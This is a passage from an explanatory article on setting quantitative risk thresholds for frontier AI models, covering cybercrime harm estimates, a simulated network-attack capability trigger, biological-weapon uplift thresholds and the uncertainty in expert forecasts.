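Defensive use of AI could lower the $68 billion total. About 73% of it comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, which companies already use AI to defend against. If those defences cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from these crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

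The $1 billion limit doesn't suit these estimates, as Anterola and colleagues partly acknowledge. SB 53 applies the limit to a single incident, while the estimates add up millions of small losses over a year. Because $1 billion is only 0.2% of $500 billion in cybercrime, any popular tool that made fraud slightly easier could exceed the limit without causing a catastrophe. Expected harm also treats 10,000 frauds of $10,000 each as equal to a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. A regulator worried about disasters would need to know the probability that losses exceed a given amount. Respondents to the outbreak survey answered this kind of question.

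The proposal recommends requiring stronger safeguards once tests show that a model can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. This trigger doesn't use the dollar figures. No model completed the attack before 2026. GPT-5.5, released that April, succeeded in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, released the same month, succeeded in three of ten at first and in six of ten in a later evaluation. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" under its policy and added safeguards, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview, the stronger model. The proposal would have applied the same rule to both companies.

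That threshold is easy to check, but leading models have crossed it, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Anterola and colleagues also propose higher levels, for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets.

For biological weapons, they conclude that nobody can yet set a threshold in this way. The number of sophisticated attacks is close to zero, so there is no record to check any term of the formula against. Once experts have estimated the chance of passing each stage of an attack, a threshold might apply when AI more than doubles the chance of completing the whole attack in at least a tenth of simulated scenarios, with the gain coming from the stages that hold attackers back today. If people already pass a stage 90% of the time, even perfect help with it raises the overall chance by only 11%.

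### Guesswork, stated or hidden

Much of this arithmetic rests on guesswork. Anterola and colleagues call their release factors "uncited author priors", and reach two figures for the same chance of success, 8.4% and 60%. In the SaferAI study, one of the nine experts gave an estimate only a third as high as the no-AI baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer regardless of how capable the AI was supposed to be.

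Numbers can also make a convenient conclusion look scientific. A company that wants to sell a model to vetted customers could assume that its checks keep out nearly all criminals. On the published estimates, letting through 0.5% of the harm possible with public access is acceptable, but 2% is too much. Without an audit, nobody outside the company could tell which figure was more accurate.

A threshold written in words also depends on these guesses. For example, a rule might require stricter safeguards once novices do five times as well with AI. By the forecasters' median estimates, a model just below that threshold could add almost 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a large outbreak. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, that would be nearly 400 expected deaths a year. A company that adopts the rule accepts some level of risk, even if it never calculates it. The SaferAI team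 also argues that publishing the numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

The reply is a convincing reason to publish estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate. They are most useful when even large errors wouldn't change the conclusion. The $68 billion estimate for public access would have to be nearly 70 times too high for the true figure to be below $1 billion. The estimate for vetted customers is less secure. It is below $1 billion on the central figures, but at the top of the range for global cybercrime, whether it stays below $1 billion depends on whether existing attackers use the AI. It also depends on an assumption about how well the vetting works, which somebody would need to measure before relying on the result.
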